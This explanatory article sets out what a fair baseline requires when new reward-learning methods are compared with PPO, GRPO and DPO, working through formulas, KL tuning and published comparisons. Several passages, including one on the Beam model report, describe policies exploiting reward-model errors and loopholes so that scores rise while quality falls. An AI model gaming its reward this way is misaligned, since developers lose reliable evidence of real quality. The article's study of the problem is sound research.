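# Comparing new reward-learning methods with PPO and GRPO: what a fair baseline requires

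## What is being compared: rewards, optimisers and their parts

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given responses. In a third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithms for this stage are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. GRPO is a variant of PPO from 2024 that needs less memory.

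Researchers who propose a new way to learn or use a reward usually support it with a table in which the new method scores higher than PPO or GRPO. How much such a table proves depends on what the competing runs had in common. PPO and GRPO are optimisers, algorithms that change the policy (the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response) so that it earns more of a reward that the developers choose separately. Ordinary PPO fine-tuning already uses a reward model, so comparing "fine-tuning with a reward model" with "PPO" does not isolate a single difference.

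*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt, the team trained a reward model to reproduce the rankings, and PPO then trained the policy to score well on that reward model. A new reward model should be compared with the old one using PPO in both runs, while a new optimiser should be compared with PPO using the same reward model in both runs. These comparisons test different claims, so a baseline that suits one can be useless for the other.

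### From a reward to an update

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $R(x,y)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives the response the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. PPO and GRPO both belong to the policy-gradient methods, which raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ by following its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

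In words, the update samples some responses and, for each, shifts the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, by an amount proportional to its advantage, $\hat A$. The advantage is the reward minus a reference value, which is roughly what the policy would earn on that prompt anyway. Suppose two equally likely responses earn 10 and 11. The raw rewards would push both up almost equally, while subtracting a reference value of 10.5 gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, a reference value that does not depend on the sampled response contributes nothing to the gradient on average. A good reference value therefore makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

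According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the reward source defines $R$ in this formula, and the optimiser determines how to estimate $\hat A$ and how far the policy may move in one update.

### PPO and its critic

Generating responses is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. The danger is that repeated steps on the same data carry the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited this by tracking a ratio $\rho_t$ for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises

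$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.12 and nothing beyond. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08. The minimum matters when a token has drifted the wrong way, because the clip then has no effect and the gradient can still pull the token back.

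PPO usually computes the remaining term, $\hat A_t$, using a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from a partial response. If the critic predicts 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, that token gets a credit of about +0.3, which PPO blends with the differences for later tokens. The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions. In language-model work, the critic is typically about as large as the policy.

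### GRPO and its groups

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the critic to save that memory and computation. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts (responses drawn from the policy during training) for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

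Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$, and the clipped objective stays as it was in PPO.

Suppose four rollouts on a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first rollout is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A correct rollout therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are correct.

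When all four rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. Every numerator is zero, whether the policy solved the problem four times or failed four times. The denominator is also zero, which implementations handle differently. The GRPO formula in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the advantages exactly zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Both runs could appear as "GRPO" in a results table, although the second updates the policy only on groups that provide a learning signal.

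Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so rewards of 10, 0, 0, 10 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1. This is convenient, but learned rewards almost never tie, so differences that may be only noise in the reward model can produce a full-sized update. For example, scores of 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.33 become advantages of roughly +0.17, −1.18, −0.51 and +1.52.

GRPO can be used with different rewards, though the literature often treats it as if it came with a particular one. The original version, in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic but scored its rollouts with a trained reward model. Many later systems pair GRPO with a verifier, a program that checks the answer, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes GRPO as omitting the reward model in favour of a rule-based reward. A claim to have beaten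 GRPO is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reward GRPO was using.

### Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO

Reward models mostly learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises

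$$\mathcal L_{R}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that probability to about 73%. The loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would not change it. GRPO cancels such shifts when it subtracts the group mean, but PPO's critic has to learn them. Two reward models that fit the preference data equally well may therefore not be equally easy for PPO to use.

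A policy that chases a learned score without restraint wanders into responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The standard remedy is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from each token's reward before computing advantages. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, alongside advantages it has already rescaled. The same $\beta$ can therefore constrain the policy strongly in one algorithm and weakly in the other, so using the same value for both does not make the two runs comparable.

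Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this same objective and skips the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known result: the best policy for a given reward is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

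where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and is impractical to compute. It never has to be computed, because the Bradley-Terry loss sees only differences between two responses to one prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

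The policy doubles as its own reward model. DPO needs no rollouts during training, only the stored pairs.

These methods keep different sets of networks in memory during training:

| Method | Networks it trains | Networks it runs frozen | Fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | yes |
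| GRPO with a verifier | policy | reference model | yes |
| DPO | policy | reference model | no |

There are exceptions. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration, which removes the need for a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* also tests an iterative version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model between rounds, so the reward changes during the run.

### What a new method changes

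New reward-learning methods change different parts of the training process. Some change the source of the reward. Pan and colleagues distinguish learned reward models, rules such as answer checking, and self-reward, where the policy's own outputs or confidence supply the score. They judge that rules are cheap and hard to exploit but give sparse feedback, that learned models give richer feedback but need expensive annotation, and that self-reward is most at risk of compounding errors. Yang and colleagues classify reward sources by what the score is based on: human judgment, a reference answer, a property of the model itself such as agreement among its samples, or an observable result in an environment.

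Other proposals make the reward denser, giving one for each reasoning step or even each token instead of one per response. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step and the algorithm normalises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −1 and +1, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, 0 and +1. With one reward per response, all the tokens would have the same advantage.

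A third kind of proposal keeps the scores but changes how training uses them. Training can use scores in a policy gradient or to filter responses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) filters: it samples responses, discards the wrong ones and runs ordinary supervised training on the rest. For the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, RFT gives the rollouts weights of 1, 0, 0, 1, whereas GRPO gives +1, −1, −1, +1. RFT therefore drops the wrong answers without directly lowering their probability. DPO uses preferences in another way, by applying a direct loss to stored pairs.

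A single method can make all of these changes, and you can rarely tell from its name which ones it makes. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, the data and its labels, the quality of value estimation and the sampling procedure confound the measured effect of a reward.

### Two clean designs and a confounded one

The first clean design holds the reward fixed and varies the optimiser. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with a new optimiser, DPPO, on two combinations of model and dataset, using the same public reward model (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) throughout. DPPO raised the reward faster and reached a higher final reward on both. Because both optimisers were trained on the same reward, this is good evidence about optimisation. It is weaker evidence that the responses got better, because a stronger optimiser is also better at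 exploiting the reward model's errors, so response quality has to be measured separately.

Even a clean comparison of optimisers can depend on how performance is measured. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an older actor-critic algorithm, on 49 Atari games, where the game supplies the reward. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when judged by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when judged by the last 100 episodes.

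The second clean design holds the optimiser fixed and varies the reward. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a reward based on agreement among rollouts and keeps GRPO as the optimiser. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the share of single sampled answers that were correct (pass@1) was 6.0 points higher than for GRPO with a plain correctness reward, and 3.7 points higher than for GRPO with a reward from a language-model judge. The 95% interval for the 6.0-point gain runs from 1.6 to 10.6, but it comes from resampling the test problems, so it leaves out how much a second training run with another seed might differ. In the same results table, the new method is also 3.2 and 1.5 points ahead of two other small models, whose scores were reported elsewhere. Those models were trained separately, so a lead over them is weak evidence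 about the reward.

Using the same algorithm doesn't by itself keep the optimiser fixed when the reward model changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* initialises the critic from the reward model, so replacing the reward model in a similar pipeline also changes the critic's starting weights. A reward model with more widely spread scores also weakens PPO's KL penalty relative to the reward, unless $\beta$ is raised to match.

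Now suppose a team changes both things at once. The scores below are invented for illustration:

| | GRPO | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 50 | 57 |
| New reward | 51 | 58 |

If the team runs only the top-left and bottom-right cells, it sees a gain of 8 points and may credit it to the new reward. The full table shows that 7 of those points come from the optimiser and 1 from the reward. If the 57 and the 51 were swapped, 7 points would come from the reward and 1 from the optimiser. If both of those cells were 50, neither change would help on its own, and the whole gain would come from combining them. The two cells the team ran would be the same in all three cases, so measuring them more precisely would not show which change produced the gain.

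*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, changes the reward and the optimiser together in one of its comparisons. It reports that GRPO beat online RFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its own latest correct answers. It credits the advantage to GRPO's graded weights, which make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely by different amounts. But the paper's summary of the methods lists a rule as the reward for online RFT and a trained model as the reward for GRPO. The explanation may well be right, particularly as the reward model had learned from labels that the rule produced, but the comparison can't establish it. A run of GRPO on the rule's ones and zeros would have supplied one of the missing combinations of reward and optimiser. The paper's comparison of step-level with response-level rewards under GRPO is much cleaner, and the step-level version came out ahead.

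*Debate as Reward* (2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, using a reward that comes from a debate among several AI agents, and tests that reward with both PPO and GRPO. The untrained model scored 3.77 for novelty, compared with 4.14 after GRPO and 3.56 after PPO. Feasibility moved in the opposite direction, falling from 4.02 to 3.82 with GRPO and rising to 4.09 with PPO. If the reward had been tested only with PPO, it would have appeared to make ideas slightly less novel. A conclusion about a reward may therefore hold only for the optimiser it was tested with, and testing a second optimiser is an easy way to check.

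DPO does not fit into any cell because it has no separate reward to hold fixed. The nearest equivalent is to hold the preference data fixed and compare whole pipelines. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using one 13-billion-parameter starting model and five preference datasets. They trained DPO directly on each dataset and PPO on a reward model built from the same data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with scores 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. They also ran the second clean design, PPO with four different reward models. The reward model that scored best on RewardBench, a test of reward models, produced the policy with the lowest average of the four, 61.6, while the best policy averaged 62.8.

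## DPO against PPO on preference data: a baseline that had not been tuned

In 2023 PPO was the standard way to train a language model on human preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues set out to show that DPO's simple loss on stored pairs could match it. They reported that DPO did as well as PPO or better on three tasks: continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising forum posts, and replying to a single user message. In 2024 two other groups repeated the comparison after tuning PPO much more carefully, and both found that PPO did better. Tuning explains part of the reversal, but the later comparisons also gave PPO other advantages that DPO did not get.

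### The 2023 experiments

The sentiment task came closest to a controlled comparison. GPT-2-large, a small language model from OpenAI, continued the first few words of a review, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to pick the better one in each of the six pairs. DPO trained on those pairs, and PPO trained on a reward model learned from them. The team also trained PPO directly on the classifier's scores, which removed reward-model error.

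Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with four target values for the KL divergence and DPO with four values of $\beta$. They measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL value, and it also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward. The researchers had taken some care with the PPO baseline, normalising its rewards, tuning its settings beyond the library's defaults and using batches of 1,024 samples.

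For summarisation, both methods started from the same six-billion-parameter SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones that people had written. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. PPO did best at 0 and could fall to the level of the base model at high temperatures, so a comparison at temperature 1 would have exaggerated DPO's lead. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. In a direct comparison with PPO, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 54% or 47% of the time, depending on the wording of its prompt.

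For dialogue, the team had no working PPO baseline. They tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, HH-RLHF (170,000 conversations with preference labels from Anthropic), but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a base 2.8-billion-parameter model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and returns the one a reward model scores highest, without any reinforcement learning. DPO matched or beat best-of-128.

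The paper describes a search over PPO's settings only for the sentiment task. On summaries, DPO led a single PPO model by 4 points, which could mean either that DPO is the better method or that the PPO run had poor settings. DPO had little tuning either, and the paper suggests that it might do better with more. On dialogue, the claim that DPO matches PPO assumes that best-of-128 performs about as well as a good PPO run would have.

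### Why one KL coefficient is not enough

Rafailov and colleagues varied the KL settings in the sentiment task because a single value of $\beta$ shows only one point of what a method can do. Suppose that a reference model writes two responses to a prompt equally often, and that one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. Under the reweighting formula behind DPO, the best policy writes the good response with probability $e^{1/\beta}/(1+e^{1/\beta})$. Three values of $\beta$ give three different results:

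| $\beta$ | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Every row is a perfect solution for the same reward. A team that ran an old method at $\beta=1$ and a new one at $\beta=0.5$ would measure a gain of 0.15 even if the two methods were identical.

The coefficient $\beta$ is also the slope of the reward-KL curve at the point where training should stop. Moving the policy further from the reference model improves the objective as long as an extra unit of KL brings more than $\beta$ of extra reward. Real optimisers fall short of the ideal curve, so PPO and DPO can end up at different KL values with the same $\beta$. It is fairer to train each method at several values of $\beta$, plot reward against KL, and compare the rewards at equal KL. The curves may cross, in which case the better method depends on how far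 from the reference model the developers are willing to go.

Best-of-N can go on the same plot. If no two responses tie, returning the best of $n$ samples gives a KL of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.9 for 128. Reaching a KL of 6 would take about 1,100 samples per prompt, and reaching 12, the highest target in the PPO sentiment runs, would take about 440,000. Best-of-N is therefore a good check on a reward model at small KL, but a poor substitute for a policy that has moved far from the reference model.

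### Why reward can rise while quality falls

Unlike most comparisons, the sentiment curves showed the true reward on their vertical axis. Usually the only score available comes from a learned reward model, and that score can rise while the responses get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the problem by putting a "gold-standard" reward model in the place of human labellers. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

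$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}$. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the entire gain is gone once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Two methods that stop at different KL values may therefore be on opposite sides of their peaks, and comparing their scores at those points is weak evidence of which method could score higher.

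Matching the KL values doesn't fully solve the problem. The same study found that reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise, so two methods at the same KL may have exploited the reward model to different degrees. At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. One method can therefore score higher than another on the learned reward at the same KL without producing better outputs.

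DPO overoptimises too, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length shifted the curves but did not prevent the decline in this score, and may have made it worse.

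The problem persists in current systems. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model for open-ended conversation, using GRPO and a reward model that compared each response with a fixed alternative. With the first version of the recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model, and with the second it levelled off early. Quality rose throughout training only after the company switched to stronger judges and comparison responses and fixed the loopholes that the policy was using. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on responses from the latest checkpoints, because older labels were not a reliable way to detect that the reward had diverged from human preferences. Anyone who used the final checkpoint of the first recipe as a baseline would have compared their new method with a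 collapsed run.

### Tuning PPO on dialogue and code

By 2024, ChatGPT and other commercial systems relied on PPO, but DPO produced many of the strongest results on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO's settings explained this apparent contradiction.

The tuning started from plain PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three techniques in turn. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. The second is a larger batch, 512 rollouts by default, which makes each update less noisy. The third replaces the frozen reference model with one that slowly follows the policy, so that the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes without tying it permanently to the SFT model.

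The test tasks included HH-RLHF and APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS scores are pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passes all the tests:

| | SFT | Plain PPO | + advantage normalisation | + large batch | + moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
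| APPS, competition | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| HH-RLHF, reward score | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |

On introductory problems, plain PPO cut the starting model's score by more than half, while PPO with all three techniques beat that model by 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues also ran an iterative version of DPO that builds its pairs from the model's own programs. It solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, 16 points more than plain PPO but 10 points less than PPO with all three techniques. A paper that used plain PPO as its baseline could therefore have truthfully reported that DPO won.

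Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but in their table advantage normalisation gives the largest gain at every level of APPS. They added the techniques in a fixed order, so we can't tell from the figures how much each would contribute by itself.

Tuning mattered much less on the dialogue dataset, for which Rafailov and colleagues had found no usable PPO model. Starting from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, plain PPO already scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO, and the three techniques together added only 0.012. Across $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, PPO's lowest score was 0.629 and DPO's highest was 0.611, so the choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain the gap.

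The dialogue scores come from a public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. PPO was trained to raise the score of a different reward model, so evaluating with that model would have inflated PPO's scores through any errors it had learned to exploit. A held-out reward model has at least partly different errors, so exploiting the training model's errors inflates the scores less. The protection is incomplete because separately trained reward models can share a bias, for example towards long answers.

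GPT-4 also compared the two methods directly on 100 queries, judging each pair in both orders. Conflicting verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point lead is roughly −4 to 28, so the lead would be weak evidence alone. Human raters gave a similar split, preferring PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%. When GPT-4 instead compared each method with the preferred responses in the dataset, the results were nearly equal, with 57 wins for PPO and 55 for DPO. The held-out reward score is the clearest sign that PPO was better on this task.

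### A counter-example, and what the code tasks compared

Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why DPO might go wrong. Suppose there are three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and that the data contain a single preference, for the first response over the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the DPO loss is

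$$\log\big(1+(p_2/p_1)^{\beta}\big)$$

This loss is lowest whenever $p_2=0$ and $p_1$ is above zero. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first, even though the data contain no evidence that the third response is good. PPO would avoid that policy because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

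The example shows what the DPO loss permits, but it doesn't show what training will produce. Real language models also give almost every response some small probability, so the penalty is never infinite. But in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some of these unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

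Something similar happened on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. After extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. This sensitivity to the starting model is a weakness of DPO, but it also makes 55.4% a poor baseline. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses before running DPO when the model that wrote the pairs is not available.

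The results on code tasks are harder to interpret because the two methods learned from different feedback. PPO wrote new programs throughout training and received 10 points for each one that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. On APPS, the team sampled five programs per problem to make preference pairs for iterative DPO. Where none of the five worked, they used the dataset's own solution as the preferred response. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, ordinary DPO learned only from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. After one epoch it solved nothing and produced many meaningless snippets, while PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and the SFT model 15.2%. The score of zero shows that this DPO run broke down, but it is weak evidence of how DPO would do with feedback as good as PPO's.

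Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO more than DPO, reversing the earlier imbalance. They improved PPO with three techniques, trained it for 16 epochs on code and chose the best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO they searched over batch sizes and a few values of $\beta$ but kept one learning rate. DPO may well have needed better settings in these experiments, as PPO had in earlier ones.

Iterative DPO gives some idea of how much the fresh responses contributed. On HH-RLHF, it trained on its own responses, with a reward model supplying the preferences, and scored 0.678. That closes about three fifths of the gap between ordinary DPO (0.611) and PPO (0.718). Much of PPO's advantage on dialogue may therefore come from training on fresh, scored responses, which a DPO pipeline can also do. The rest could come from the PPO update itself or from the difference in tuning.

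### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues came closer to giving both methods the same feedback. Their comparison on equal preference data, which gave PPO its average lead of 0.7 points, used up to 60,908 labelled pairs per dataset and took PPO's prompts from the same data. The team also searched over the settings of both methods in pilot runs, trying three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and four KL coefficients and several batch sizes for PPO. They then averaged the results of 11 benchmarks, which cover factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following:

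| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, and the team's paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.05. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B as the base model and a reward model the same size as the policy, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO scored 64.1. The direction of the result is therefore fairly credible.

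PPO's average lead is small, though. Changing the preference data moved DPO's average by as much as 6.3 points, nine times that lead. Scores also varied between runs. The PPO set-up that scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback scored 61.7 in another of the paper's experiments, a difference larger than PPO's lead on two of the five datasets.

Some of PPO's gains in particular skills depend heavily on one dataset. Its average safety lead of 2.3 points comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average. A developer who trained on UltraFeedback would have no reason to expect safer responses from PPO.

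### Equal data, unequal compute

Both methods used the same labels, but PPO used far more computation. On UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days to train, plus roughly 10 hours for the reward model, while DPO took 9 hours. If the hardware was the same, PPO used about nine times as much computation. Generating rollouts took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

In a side experiment, Ivison and colleagues came close to giving PPO and DPO equal training time. They cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses for 512 prompts at once instead of 64. The rollouts were then slightly out of date by the time the policy learned from them, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO's lead on this dataset almost disappears when both methods train the policy for roughly the same time. The 12 hours don't include training the reward model.

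DPO might not have improved with nine times the compute. It had already gone through its fixed set of pairs three times, and more passes might only have overfitted them. It would be better to use the extra compute to generate new responses and label them with the same reward model, as in iterative DPO. Comparing that with PPO at equal compute would test the update rule more directly. The comparison that Ivison and colleagues ran is still the relevant one for a developer with a fixed set of labels and plenty of compute.

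### What best-of-N showed about the reward models

PPO can also benefit from a reward model that is larger than the policy. The four reward models that Ivison and colleagues compared had 13 billion or 70 billion parameters and learned either from UltraFeedback alone or from a mixture of datasets about four times as large. Besides using them in PPO, the team tested each one with best-of-16. All four reward models chose from the same 16 responses per prompt, so any difference in the results came from the reward model. The table shows the average best-of-16 gain on tasks with long responses, the accuracy on GSM8K (a benchmark of school mathematics problems), and the overall average after PPO:

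| Reward model | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | Overall average, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | +7.3 | 60.5% | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 67.0% | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | +9.5 | 67.5% | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The SFT model scored 46.0% on GSM8K. PPO training raised the score to 51.0% with the 13B mixture reward model and 51.5% with the 70B one. With best-of-16 sampling, the scores were 60.5% and 67.5%. The larger reward model was much better at recognising good answers among the SFT model's samples, but PPO did not turn most of that ability into a better policy. A team that tests a new reward model only with PPO can easily miss this kind of improvement.

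PPO can outperform best-of-N. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges open-ended responses, PPO with the 70B mixture model won 31.6% of comparisons and best-of-16 won 19.0%. Best-of-16 also has to generate 16 responses every time someone uses the model, while PPO generates its extra samples during training.

The reward models also needed different KL coefficients. Lowering $\beta$ sharply reduced overall performance with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model but did less harm with the 70B one, so the team used 0.0325 for the larger reward models and 0.05 for the smaller ones. Using 0.05 throughout would have put the larger models at a disadvantage.

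Even for a single reward model, no single checkpoint was best on every benchmark. Over three epochs of PPO, scores on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving, while scores on GSM8K peaked after one epoch and scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, peaked after half an epoch. A team that chose its checkpoint using AlpacaEval 2 would have trained well past the best point for the other two.

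### When theory predicts a difference

With enough data and perfect optimisation, DPO and PPO should arrive at the same policy, because they start from the same objective. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the networks are too limited to represent the solution. They first assumed unlimited preference data and perfect training, and compared DPO with the two-stage pipeline of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning:

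| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent the best policy | two-stage pipeline at least as good | either may win |

When the policy model is the weaker component, the two-stage pipeline can still learn the correct reward and then optimize for the best policy that model can represent. DPO instead fits the policy to the preferences, and the policy that fits them best may not earn the most reward. Training DPO on fresh responses doesn't always remove this disadvantage. When the reward model is the weaker component, its errors carry over to the policy, and DPO avoids them because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

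Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large and three seeds, using a version of DPO that trains on fresh responses. Reinforcement learning with the true reward beat DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. DPO won when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. The experiments are small, but they change one thing at a time, which the larger comparisons rarely do.

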